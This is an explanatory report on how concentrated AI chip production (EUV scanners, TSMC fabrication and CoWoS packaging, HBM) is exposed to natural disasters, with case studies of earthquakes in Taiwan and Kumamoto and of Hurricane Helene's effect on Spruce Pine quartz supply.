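# How disasters, sabotage and concentrated chip production could slow AI progress

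## How AI chips are made and where production is concentrated

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. Developers call the computing capacity these chips provide "compute". More compute lets them train larger systems, run more experiments and serve more customers, so the supply of accelerators is one of the limits on how fast AI advances.

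AI chips are made through a long international supply chain, and at several stages one company or one island accounts for most of the world's output. An earthquake, cyberattack or war that disrupted one of these stages could delay AI development in distant countries. The effect could be smaller than the concentration suggests, because chips already in data centers would keep working and other plants might make up some of the lost production. Much depends on how chips are made and how quickly a stopped plant can restart.

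### From design to data center

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. Nvidia and AMD design GPUs for sale, while companies including Google, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Meta, OpenAI and Groq are developing AI chips of their own, according to *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026*, a forecast by the Taipei market research firm TrendForce. None of these companies runs a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. Their engineers use specialized software to lay out billions of transistors. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* notes that nobody can design a leading-edge chip (one that uses the most advanced production process in volume use) without the latest software.

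The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected market shares for each step of the chip supply chain. Three firms hold 74% of the market for design software, and analysts estimate that Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of work by the research institute Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power lower, at a little over 60%, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest. The two figures probably differ because Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves, and market sales don't include those chips.

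Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Five firms make 90% of wafers. A fab then builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. Machines coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and a scanner projects the circuit pattern onto the film. Gases or chemicals etch away the areas that the film leaves bare, charged particles alter the silicon's electrical properties, and deposited metal links the transistors. The cycle repeats hundreds of times. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) gives a total of 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product.

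Chipmakers name their processes in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means a more advanced process, though it no longer corresponds to a particular dimension of the transistor. Cloud AI accelerators are made with processes at 5 nm and below. The OECD's *The chip landscape* reports that fabs need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners for these processes, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Other tools have a few more suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) reports that three companies from the United States and Japan hold 70% to 80% of sales in deposition, and in material removal and cleaning.

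Very few companies can use these machines to make the most advanced chips. In 2023, the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* named three that could make logic chips, the kind that calculate, below 10 nm at commercial scale: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung and Intel. TSMC is by far the largest contract chipmaker, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) put TSMC's 2025 sales at $122.54 billion, or 69.9% of the contract chipmaking market, and second-placed Samsung's at $12.63 billion. Focus Taiwan later reported that TSMC's share had reached 72.5% by the second quarter of 2026 and that its 3 nm and 5 nm lines had no spare capacity.

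An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. Memory production depends more on South Korea than on Taiwan. The OECD estimates that South Korea's capacity for ordinary memory chips is nearly twice that of China, which has the second-largest capacity.

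Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one accelerator. TSMC's main version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a base with dense, fine wiring. Ordinary packaging is a low-margin business with plants across China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia, but TSMC does about 90% of CoWoS packaging. Even a flawless processor is of no use to a data center until it has gone through this step. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, gives TSMC's capacity targets as 165,000 wafers a month for its 3 nm process and 125,000 for CoWoS.

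Contract manufacturers then mount the finished accelerators on boards, add networking, power and cooling, and ship the servers to data centers. Akimitsu lists no share for this step. Assembly needs neither a cleanroom nor an EUV scanner, so it should be easier to move than the earlier steps. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

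### Measuring the concentration

To compare such different markets, Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities apply to mergers. The calculation squares each participant's market share, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. If three suppliers hold 57%, 22% and 21%, the squares are 3,249, 484 and 441, so the index is 4,174. Akimitsu reports the same value for HBM, where the leading firm has about 57%. Dividing 10,000 by 4,174 shows that this is the score a market of about 2.4 equal-sized firms would have. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

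| Step or input | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not available |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | not available |
| Wafer-fab equipment | 70% (five firms) | not available |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
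| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Most of these are market figures for 2025, which Akimitsu compiled in July 2026. The index values are minimums. For packaging, Akimitsu counts only TSMC's 90% share, which gives 8,100, and leaves out the other 10%, as if it were split among a very large number of tiny firms. If a single rival held that 10%, the index would be 8,200.

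The table lists both companies and countries, which are vulnerable to different shocks. When one firm dominates, as TSMC does in packaging, a problem inside the firm, such as faulty software or a bad chemical delivery, can affect all its sites at once. An earthquake or blockade hits every company in the area, so competing suppliers offer no protection if they are all in the same place. Shared inputs are a third kind of exposure, since fabs in Arizona and Taiwan would both stop if they ran out of the same photoresist.

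For most of these inputs, a shortage is a greater danger than a high price. Akimitsu shows why with the input's cost share, θ = px/C, where p is the price of the input, x is the quantity in each product and C is the product's total cost. A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. If gallium, a metal refined almost entirely in China, made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would raise that cost by only 0.9%, but without gallium nobody could make a chip that requires it. China began to license gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

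A high HHI does not by itself prove that a step is fragile. BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* counted more than 50 points in the chain where one region holds over 65% of the market, but noted that the risk varies among them. Inventories and the time needed to build a substitute matter as much as market share, and the HHI measures neither. ASML's HHI is the highest possible, yet if it stopped shipping scanners tomorrow, fabs' expansion would suffer well before their production did, because they could keep using the scanners they have for as long as maintenance and spare parts held out.

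### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan

The 92% in the table is older than the other figures. Akimitsu takes it from 2021 research, and BCG gave the same number for capacity below 10 nm, with the remaining 8% in South Korea. Those processes were still very new in 2019 and made up only about 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity.

Later estimates of Taiwan's share are lower. Using the same definition, the Semiconductor Industry Association put Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31% in 2022. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites TrendForce figures that give Taiwan 68% of capacity at 16/14 nm and more advanced processes in 2023, and 80% of the capacity that uses EUV. TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) expected the 68% to fall to 60% by 2027, as chipmakers open plants abroad.

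Estimates of a country's advanced chipmaking capacity depend heavily on which processes count as advanced. The Semiconductor Industry Association found that the United States had no capacity below 10 nm in 2022. The OECD, using a 20 nm cutoff and data from September 2025, puts US capacity at 0.84 million wafers a month (in units of eight-inch wafers), compared with 1.55 million for Taiwan. Some of the difference between the two US figures is new construction, but much of it must come from older processes that the wider definition includes.

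For 2026, a Taiwanese share of between 60% and 80% of all advanced logic chips fits the published estimates better than 92% does. Taiwan's share of AI accelerators is probably higher, because regional capacity figures include the fabs of Samsung and Intel, which make many chips for other purposes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both companies had 2 nm products on the market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. Those products were a phone processor and a laptop processor. An accelerator designer leaving TSMC would have to adapt the design to another company's process and, in most cases, would still need packaging from TSMC.

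Forecasts for later years put Taiwan's share even lower. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) cites a TrendForce estimate of about 55% in 2030. Such forecasts rely on announced plants, some of which are never built. The Semiconductor Industry Association's map of investments in 2024 still included Intel's €30 billion fab in Magdeburg, which *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) lists as cancelled.

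### Why a fab restarts slowly

A fab holds far more unfinished work than a car plant, and much of it can spoil if production stops, whereas half-built cars can sit on the line until work resumes. A wafer takes about 12 weeks to pass through an average fab and 14 to 20 weeks through an advanced one, according to BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, so a fab holds three to five months of production as unfinished wafers. If TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at their target of 165,000 wafers a month, they would contain roughly 530,000 to 760,000 unfinished wafers, assuming a cycle time of 14 to 20 weeks.

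An interruption can ruin some of the wafers in production. Certain steps have to follow one another within hours, and a wafer that waits too long with a bare surface reacts with the air. City air also contains about 35 million particles of half a micron or larger per cubic meter, while a chipmaking cleanroom is supposed to contain none. When the power fails and the fans stop, particles settle on wafers and inside machines. How many wafers the fab loses depends on the length of the stoppage and on the steps they had reached. In the worst case, the fab would have to scrap them all and start with blank wafers, and it would deliver no finished ones for 14 to 20 weeks after restarting.

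The tools also take time to bring back into service. A scanner has to align each pattern with the previous ones to within a few nanometers, and a jolt too weak to crack a wall can put it out of alignment. Engineers must recalibrate the machines, run test wafers and measure the results before they resume making customers' chips. A fab uses more than 50 types of equipment and hundreds of materials, and a fault in any one of them can spoil the chips.

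A chip plant cannot easily buy a missing material from a new supplier. Chipmakers first qualify each supplier by testing its product on real wafers over a long period, because impurities too small for ordinary chemical analysis to detect may still ruin transistors. Makers of the most delicate materials, such as the photoresist for EUV scanners, often prefer to keep production close to their main bases, partly because consistent quality is hard to achieve elsewhere.

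Other fabs could offer only limited help if an advanced plant were lost. Of the 48 plants in the OECD data that can make logic chips below 20 nm, 96% make nothing else, and a plant for older chips cannot switch to advanced ones without new machines. A 2021 estimate by BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association put the cost of building an advanced logic plant at up to $20 billion, and construction takes years. Losing one of the 48 plants would still leave most of the world's advanced capacity intact, although fewer of them have the EUV equipment that accelerators require.

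### Installed compute and chip output

Halting a fab that makes AI chips reduces chip output, the flow of new AI chips each month, but leaves installed compute, the stock of AI chips already running in data centers, in place. Once an accelerator is in a server, it can keep running with electricity, cooling and occasional repairs, whatever happens to the plant that made it.

Epoch AI estimates both quantities in "H100-equivalents". The H100, an Nvidia accelerator, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Newer chips count for more in proportion to their peak speed, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The method relies on chip specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that its uncertainty ranges mostly span a factor of two. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch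 AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The lower figure assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold, which implies sales of about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, or about 1.3 million a month.

A complete halt at that point would have eliminated the 1.3 million a month but not affected the 20 million. The effect would have been delayed, because chips that had already left the fab would have continued through packaging, server assembly and installation. Data centers would have kept receiving new machines for weeks or months after the last wafer came off the line. For the same reason, deliveries would have stayed low for months after the fab restarted.

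World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70% of installed compute is less than a year old, and about 90% is less than two years old. Retirements hardly affect the total, because accelerators last for several years and older ones make up a small share of it. A developer who lost all access to new chips could therefore keep every current system running, but could no longer count on having three times as much compute a year later.

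## Earthquakes at chip plants, from Taiwan in 1999 to Kumamoto in 2026

Taiwan has about 2,200 earthquakes a year, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *$2.2 trillion Nvidia is colliding with Taiwan's biggest earthquake in 25 years*. Most are too weak to affect a fab. A few have stopped production at TSMC's plants on the island, and in July 2026 an earthquake stopped its plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. TSMC usually had most of its machines running again within days. Whether it would recover as quickly from a future earthquake depends mainly on how hard the ground shakes at the fab, which can't be determined from the earthquake's magnitude.

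### What shaking does to a fab

An earthquake's magnitude measures the energy released at its source, while its intensity measures how hard the ground shakes at a particular place. Each whole step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, but a magnitude 7 earthquake 100 kilometers away can still damage a fab less than a magnitude 6 earthquake close by. Japan and Taiwan both use an intensity scale that runs up to 7, with levels 5 and 6 each split into lower and upper. Company statements sometimes mix up the two measures. TSMC (2024) told investors that an earthquake of magnitude 7.2 had struck Taiwan and that the "maximum magnitude of our fabs was 5", but the 5 must be an intensity.

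When the shaking starts, chipmaking machines shut down automatically to prevent damage. Valves close off dangerous gases, and staff leave the building if the shaking passes a set threshold. Wafers can crack in their carriers or slide off storage shelves. Furnaces are especially vulnerable because each one heats a hundred or more wafers at a time in a tall quartz rack. Other wafers stay intact, but the interrupted step leaves them with a film that is too thick or a pattern in the wrong place. Fortune (2024) noted that a single vibration can destroy entire batches of chips.

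Engineers restart a fab in a fixed order, according to an analyst at the Taiwanese technology news and research company Digitimes cited in 聯合新聞網's *熊本強震對台積電第3季營收影響有限 餘震成為機台復工最大變數* (2026), a United Daily News article. They first check safety and the supplies of power, water and gas, then inspect, recalibrate and test each machine. A machine that fails its test needs another calibration or a visit from its manufacturer. When production resumes, fabs usually make low-risk products first. The analyst warned that although most machines may be running within hours, full recovery could take days, weeks or even months.

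The supply of technicians can also limit how fast plants recover. *震度7の熊本地震の揺れで示された半導体産業の耐震力* (2026), an article from the Japanese business site Toyo Keizai Online, points out that few people can service lithography machines and that checking even one takes time. After an earthquake, several fabs ask for the same specialists at once, and the equipment makers have to decide which plant to help first.

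### The record since 1999

The table below compares six earthquakes that affected chip plants in Taiwan or Japan. It also includes the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes, which did much more damage to the local chip industry than the 2026 earthquake there. The costs are not strictly comparable because some are company losses after insurance and others are outside estimates.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Location or shaking at the fabs | Downtime | Wafers lost or delayed | Stated cost |
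|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nantou, Taiwan, September 1999 | 7.6 | About 100 km from Hsinchu | Days without grid power | Not available | Not available |
| Southern Taiwan, February 2016 | 6.4 | Tainan fabs affected, Hsinchu and Taichung unaffected | Deliveries up to 50 days late | About 100,000 12-inch and 20,000 8-inch wafers delayed | 2.4 points of TSMC's quarterly operating margin |
| Kumamoto, Japan, April 2016 | 7.3 (larger shock) | Close to the fabs, two shocks of intensity 7 | Sony 3.5 months, Renesas over a month | Not available | Not available |
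| Hualien, Taiwan, April 2024 | 7.2 | Intensity 5 at Hsinchu, 4 at Tainan | Up to three days for most tools | Some scrapped | About NT$3 billion (TSMC, after insurance) |
| Chiayi, Taiwan, January 2025 | 6.4 | Near Tainan | A few days | Some scrapped | About NT$5.3 billion (TSMC, after insurance) |
| Off Yilan, Taiwan, December 2025 | 7.0 | Intensity 4 at Hsinchu | About two days | Not available | Tens of billions of NT$ for the whole sector (press reports) |
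| Kumamoto, Japan, July 2026 | 7.1 | Intensity 5-upper at TSMC's fab | About a week at TSMC, two to three weeks at Sony | Not available | About $14 million for a week's halt at TSMC (analyst's estimate) |

The 1999 earthquake killed 2,415 people, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*TSMC 구마모토공장, 지진으로 일주일 멈춰도 3분기 매출 0.03%만 손실*). It also brought down much of Taiwan's electricity grid, and it took days to restore power to the fabs at Hsinchu, far north of the epicenter. TSMC reported no serious loss of power at its fabs in the 2016, 2024 or 2025 earthquakes, so those tested its buildings and machines but revealed little about how well its plants would cope if the grid failed too.

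TSMC's first estimates of the damage from the February 2016 earthquake were far too optimistic. On the day of the earthquake, TSMC (2016) expected to restore more than 95% of its tools within two or three days and to lose no more than 1% of the quarter's shipments. Eleven days later, it announced that more wafers were damaged than it had first thought and that repairs would take longer. Deliveries from Fab 14A, one of its Tainan plants, would be 10 to 50 days late, and about 100,000 wafers would reach customers a quarter later than planned. TSMC expected capacity of about 10 million wafers that year, so the delayed wafers were roughly 4% of a quarter's capacity.

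The delay at Fab 14B, also in Tainan, was negligible, so an earthquake can affect plants in the same city very differently. Other orders and a favorable exchange rate more than made up for TSMC's missing shipments, but the earthquake still took 2.4 percentage points off its operating margin, or about NT$4.9 billion ($147 million) on quarterly revenue of NT$203.5 billion. A customer who relied entirely on Fab 14A would have had a much worse quarter than TSMC did. If that plant had made all the world's AI accelerators, the earthquake could have delayed some of their supply by up to seven weeks.

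The April 2024 earthquake was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, but it struck off the east coast, and most of TSMC's plants are in the west. Chen's *Latest Update* lists intensities of 5 at the Hsinchu, Longtan and Zhunan science parks and 4 at Taichung and Tainan. TSMC restored more than 70% of its tools within ten hours and the rest by the end of the third day, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). None of its EUV scanners were damaged. But TrendForce (2024) reported that some production lines in harder-hit areas still needed calibration on April 5. TSMC scrapped some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production by the end of June. Chen and Lin put its loss after insurance at about NT$3 billion ($92 million).

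An earthquake on January 21, 2025 released about a sixteenth as much energy as the 2024 one, yet it cost TSMC more. Taipei Times (2025) placed the epicenter in southeastern Chiayi County, which borders Tainan. Taiwan News (2025) reported that TSMC evacuated fabs in its southern and central science parks. The company resumed normal production within a few days, but aftershocks continued through the Lunar New Year holiday and ruined more wafers. TSMC (2025) estimated its loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion ($161 million). It lowered its revenue forecast to the bottom of a range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion but left its full-year forecast unchanged.

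On December 27, 2025, another large earthquake struck 32 kilometers off Yilan, on the northeast coast, at a depth of 73 kilometers. Martin (2025), in *6.6-magnitude earthquake rattles Taiwan*, gives magnitudes of both 6.6 and 7.0. The intensity reached only 4 at Hsinchu, where TSMC evacuated a small number of fabs. TSMC was close to full production by December 29, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025), which also repeated press reports that the sector had lost tens of billions of Taiwan dollars. That would be several times TSMC's loss in either of the two previous earthquakes, even though the shaking at Hsinchu was weaker than in 2024. The reported figure covers more companies, but it is still hard to reconcile with such a quick recovery, and it deserves less weight than the losses in TSMC's accounts.

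TSMC's losses from the earthquakes of February 2016, April 2024 and January 2025 add up to about $400 million, or a third of one percent of its 2025 sales. Insurance covered some of the damage, so the physical losses were larger than that. The delay matters more to AI developers than the cost, and after these earthquakes most of the missing chips arrived weeks late.

### Kumamoto, July 2026

The earthquake struck at 4:27 p.m. on July 28, at a depth of about 10 kilometers. Chen (2026), in *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*, reported the maximum intensity of 7 in the city of Uki and the town of Hikawa. In Kikuyo, where TSMC has its fab, the intensity was 5-upper, three levels below the maximum. TSMC runs the plant through Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), a joint venture in which Sony, the car-parts maker Denso and Toyota hold minority stakes.

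JASM evacuated its workers and none were hurt, although the earthquake killed at least 13 people in southern Japan. The building passed its structural inspection, and Mint reported that some operations resumed the same evening. Recalibrating the machines took longer. Three days after the earthquake, power and water were normal but engineers were still checking equipment, according to *熊本地震* (2026) from the Hong Kong news outlet Sing Tao Headline (星島頭條). TSMC sent engineers from Taiwan to help. Production returned to its previous level on August 3, according to Toyo Keizai. The next day TSMC announced that operations were fully back to normal, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026).

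While the plant was still recovering, the Digitimes analyst estimated how much revenue a week's halt would put at risk. JASM was making about 20,000 wafers a month, and the analyst assumed an average price of $3,000 each:

20,000 wafers × $3,000 = $60 million a month, or about $2 million a day

$2 million × 7 days = $14 million

$14 million ÷ $45.2 billion (TSMC's expected revenue for the quarter) ≈ 0.03%

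The calculation treats TSMC's lost production as permanent, so it overstates the loss if the plant can catch up. It also leaves out repairs and scrapped wafers, which would add to the loss.

The 0.03% figure is a poor guide to the effect of an earthquake in Taiwan. It was small partly because JASM was running well below its planned capacity of 55,000 wafers a month, but even a full plant would have put only about $39 million at risk, or 0.09% of the quarter's revenue. The more important reason is that JASM's 12 nm to 28 nm processes produce inexpensive chips for cameras, cars and industrial equipment, while AI accelerators need processes at 5 nm and below. JASM brought in about 0.12% of TSMC's profit in the first quarter of 2026, and all of TSMC's overseas fabs together bring in less than 5%, according to 聯合新聞網's *熊本強震 法人估對台積電影響小於1%*.

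TSMC's expected revenue for the quarter is about $3.4 billion a week, nearly all of it from Taiwan. Halting every fab there for a week would therefore put more than 200 times as much revenue at risk as halting Kumamoto for a week. It would also stop most of the world's production of AI accelerators, whereas Kumamoto made none. Kumamoto will start making them if TSMC opens its second fab there, a 3 nm plant, in 2028 as planned. The earthquake did not delay its construction.

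Even for Kumamoto, revenue doesn't fully measure the harm a halt could do. The analyst noted that some of the plant's customers cannot quickly move production elsewhere, because carmakers and other buyers have to approve the process and plant that make their chips. A long halt could have cost those customers far more than it cost TSMC.

### Tokyo Electron and Sony

For AI, the greater danger in Kumamoto was a long stoppage at Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking machines at two plants in the prefecture. These machines include coater/developers, which spread photoresist on wafers and develop the pattern after the scanner has exposed it. In News On Japan's *Will Kumamoto Quake Drive Overseas Chipmakers Away?*, the consultant Satoshi Oyama estimates that Tokyo Electron has more than 90% of the world market for coater/developers and close to 100% for the most advanced processes. A shortage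 would have delayed new production lines but would not have stopped existing fabs.

Oyama recalled that the 2016 earthquakes had shut some facilities for about a month, when the chip market was weak. In 2026, demand for AI chips was so strong that major chipmakers were already waiting for machines, and a month's delay would have hurt them more. But Tokyo Electron's finance chief reported no major damage to buildings or equipment, and the company restarted full production on August 3, six days after the earthquake.

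Sony's plant took longer to recover, but its closure had little direct effect on AI because the plant makes image sensors for cameras, surveillance systems and cars. Sony began to restart it in stages on August 4 and aimed to reach the previous level of production by mid-August. PetaPixel's *Sony's Sensor Factory Is Back to Full Operation After Major Earthquake* (2026) confirmed on August 21 that the plant was fully operating again.

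Sony's plant is in Kikuyo, the same town as JASM, so the ground probably shook about as hard at both. If so, the difference in recovery time must come largely from the plants themselves. JASM opened at the end of 2024 with modern seismic protection, while Sony's plant was already there in 2016. JASM also had a lighter workload, so it may have had fewer machines to recalibrate before returning to its earlier output.

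### Bracing, dampers and drills

Chipmakers have tried to fix the weaknesses each earthquake exposed. Rogelberg reports that after the February 2016 earthquake, TSMC braced the ceilings of its Tainan fabs and fitted stoppers to storage shelves to keep wafers from sliding off. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC describes stronger anchors for its tools, seismic isolation to reduce the shaking that reaches them, and preparations for salvaging damaged machines. The company has built these measures into the design of its new fabs and holds regular drills.

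Companies in Kumamoto made similar changes after 2016, as 聯合新聞網's *汲取2016年地震經驗 熊本半導體業將逐步復工* describes. Tokyo Electron reinforced its plants. Sony installed a system to predict ground motion and worked with other manufacturers on a written recovery plan and common standards for safety checks. JASM's building reduces the force that reaches the machines and has dampers that absorb the energy of the shaking. Renesas, which makes chips for cars, revised its recovery plans after the earthquakes of 2011 and 2016, and one of its Kumamoto plants was back at full capacity within three days of the 2026 earthquake.

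Oyama, who worked at a Fujitsu factory during three major earthquakes, says plants usually recover faster from a second earthquake than from the first, and faster still from a third, because the staff have detailed manuals by then.

Backup power offers more limited protection. Generators and batteries can keep safety systems, ventilation and some sensitive machines running, but a large fab uses too much electricity to continue normal production without the grid. Better anchors and dampers would not have kept Hsinchu's fabs running in 1999, when they lost grid power.

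### Do quick recoveries show that fabs are resilient?

In *The Chip Insider®*, a commentary on the 2024 earthquake, TechInsights notes that TSMC's fabs were operating again within a day and credits decades of preparation. It calculates from the share of wafers lost that TSMC's earthquake readiness has improved 56,000-fold since 1995. But wafer losses also depend on how hard an earthquake shakes a fab, and in 2024 the shaking at TSMC's fabs did not exceed 5 on a scale that goes up to 7.

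TSMC's newer fabs appeared to recover especially quickly from the 2024 earthquake. More than 80% of their tools were running within ten hours, compared with just over 70% across the company. TSMC's example was Fab 18 in Tainan, where the shaking had an intensity of only 4. Modern design may have helped, but a plant there would probably have recovered faster anyway because the shaking was weaker.

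The two Kumamoto earthquakes seem to offer a better test, since many of the same companies went through both. In 2016, the earthquake damaged Sony's plant so badly that people reportedly said they could see the sky from the cleanroom. Toyo Keizai puts the plant's full recovery at three and a half months, whereas Sing Tao Headline says it took more than three months to restart and another two to regain normal output. Renesas took more than a month to return to its usual number of wafer starts at its Kawashiri plant. After the 2026 earthquake, Sony recovered in two to three weeks.

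The companies credit their preparations for the improvement. The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun gave another explanation, which 명 (2026) reported in *다시 뛰기 시작하는 日구마모토… 반도체 정상화 속도*. The 2016 epicenter was close to the main chip plants, which had to withstand two shocks of intensity 7. In 2026, the epicenter was farther away and no large aftershock followed. Both explanations are plausible, and two cases aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. Sony's preparations may have saved it weeks of repairs, but nobody knows how well the reinforced plant would have withstood the shaking of 2016.

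The same uncertainty applies even more to Taiwan. Its largest earthquakes since 2016 struck off the east or northeast coast, far from the main fabs. The two moderate earthquakes near Tainan, both magnitude 6.4, each cost TSMC more than the magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Hualien. A strong earthquake close to the fabs could therefore be considerably worse than any that TSMC's advanced fabs have been through.

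### A strong earthquake near Hsinchu or Tainan

Such an earthquake is geologically possible, because active faults run close to both cities. They include the Hsincheng fault near Hsinchu and the Hsinhua fault near Tainan, which last ruptured in 1946. After the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake, Taiwan's former interior minister Lee Hong-yuan warned of the danger to greater Taipei, where he said strain had been building for about 300 years. Segye Ilbo reports his estimate that a magnitude 7.1 earthquake there would leave at least 35,000 older buildings half destroyed or worse. His warning concerns housing in the capital, though, and doesn't cover the probability of a strong earthquake near Hsinchu or Tainan or the damage it would do to a fab.

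After a strong earthquake near Hsinchu, TSMC might lack several things that helped it recover in the past. Its plants kept their power and water in 2016, 2024 and 2025, but a strong earthquake nearby could cut both, along with roads and gas pipelines. Many employees would have damaged homes and injured relatives. TSMC also relied on help from places that the earthquakes had spared, sending staff from Hsinchu and Taichung to Tainan in 2016 and engineers from Taiwan to Japan in 2026. Equipment makers had to divide their technicians between JASM and Sony in Kumamoto, and many more fabs around Hsinchu would need them at once.

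Sony's experience in 2016 gives a rough idea of how long one badly damaged fab could be out of action. Suppose an advanced fab in Taiwan needed three and a half months to restart and lost every wafer in process. New wafers would then take 14 to 20 weeks to pass through the plant, so its customers would receive no finished wafers for seven to eight months. This scenario is pessimistic because a damaged fab could probably restart some lines earlier and save some of its wafers. But a newer plant isn't certain to do better, since EUV scanners are larger and more complex than anything in Sony's plant and come from a single supplier.

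A single local earthquake would be unlikely to wreck all of TSMC's sites in Taiwan because they are spread out. Hsinchu and Tainan are about 200 kilometers apart, with Taichung between them, and the February 2016 earthquake that delayed so many wafers at Tainan did not affect the fabs in the other two cities. But a local earthquake could disrupt the entire island's supply of AI chips if it hit the plants that use a particular manufacturing process or do most of the advanced packaging. TSMC warns in its annual report that a prolonged disruption from a natural disaster could reduce its manufacturing capacity and cause it to lose important customers.

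## Storms, drought and power cuts: Spruce Pine, Austin and Taiwan's water

Storms and droughts seldom damage a fab directly. They are more likely to cut off something it needs, such as electricity, water or a material from a distant supplier. How much production the fab loses then depends on how long it can run without that supply. Companies can stockpile months of solid materials, but a large fab can't store enough electricity to run normally for even a day, and its water tanks soon run down.

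### The quartz mines at Spruce Pine

Hurricane Helene flooded the mountains of western North Carolina in late September 2024. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp mine very pure quartz that wafer makers depend on near the town of Spruce Pine, and both companies stopped work on September 26. Transport Topics' *Chip Firms Monitor Quartz Supplies After Hurricane Hits Mines* cites a BloombergNEF estimate that the two operations supply more than 80% of the world's commercial high-purity quartz. S&P Global's *Hurricane Helene* puts the area's share at over 70%. Neither figure is easy to check, because the US Geological Survey has no data on world production.

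The quartz is used for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon, not for the chips themselves. In the Czochralski process, they dip a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull it out as it turns. The silicon solidifies on the seed as one large crystal, which they slice into wafers. The hot crucible dissolves slightly into the melt, so impurities in the quartz can get into the silicon. Crucibles weigh 5 to 50 kilograms and last for three to twelve uses, according to Smith, a distributor of electronic components, so wafer makers need a steady supply.

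A temporary closure at Spruce Pine reduces wafer production only if it outlasts the stocks of quartz and crucibles. In early coverage, the news outlet Hunterbrook quoted the writer Ed Conway, who argues that without this quartz there would be no crucibles and no wafers, and so "the end of computer chip manufacture as we know it." That may be true if the quartz is lost permanently.

Those stocks were large. Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies* reported that the main wafer makers held enough for three to eight months. The Quartz Corp (2024) also had raw quartz in Norway, where it purifies the material, and safety stocks of finished products. GlobalWafers, which supplies TSMC, told Taipei Times that its crucible suppliers had sufficient inventory. Turning quartz sand into wafers takes several months, as heise online's *Hurricane Helene disrupts chip supply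 chain* pointed out, so a shortage at the mines would have taken a while to reach the fabs. Semiconductor Digest, however, warned that stocks might last only a few months and that no other large source was economically viable.

The mines reopened well before then. Sibelco had suffered only minor damage and its finished stock was intact, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*, but it needed electricity. On October 10, two weeks after the shutdown, it announced that it had restarted production. Goodin (2025) reports in the US Geological Survey review *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* that both companies returned to full capacity and resumed shipments in October. The interruption therefore lasted five weeks at most, while the lowest estimate of wafer makers' stocks was three months' supply.

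Helene almost certainly did not reduce the world's chip production. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Infineon all said they expected no disruption, according to Tom's Hardware, and Goodin's review mentions no shortage. Wafer shipments rose 5.9% in the third quarter of 2024, but that quarter ended four days after the mines closed, so the increase doesn't measure the storm's effect. Inventories were still generally high throughout the supply chain, according to the same industry figures, which TechPowerUp published. If the hurricane had hit during a wafer shortage, there might have been less stock to draw on.

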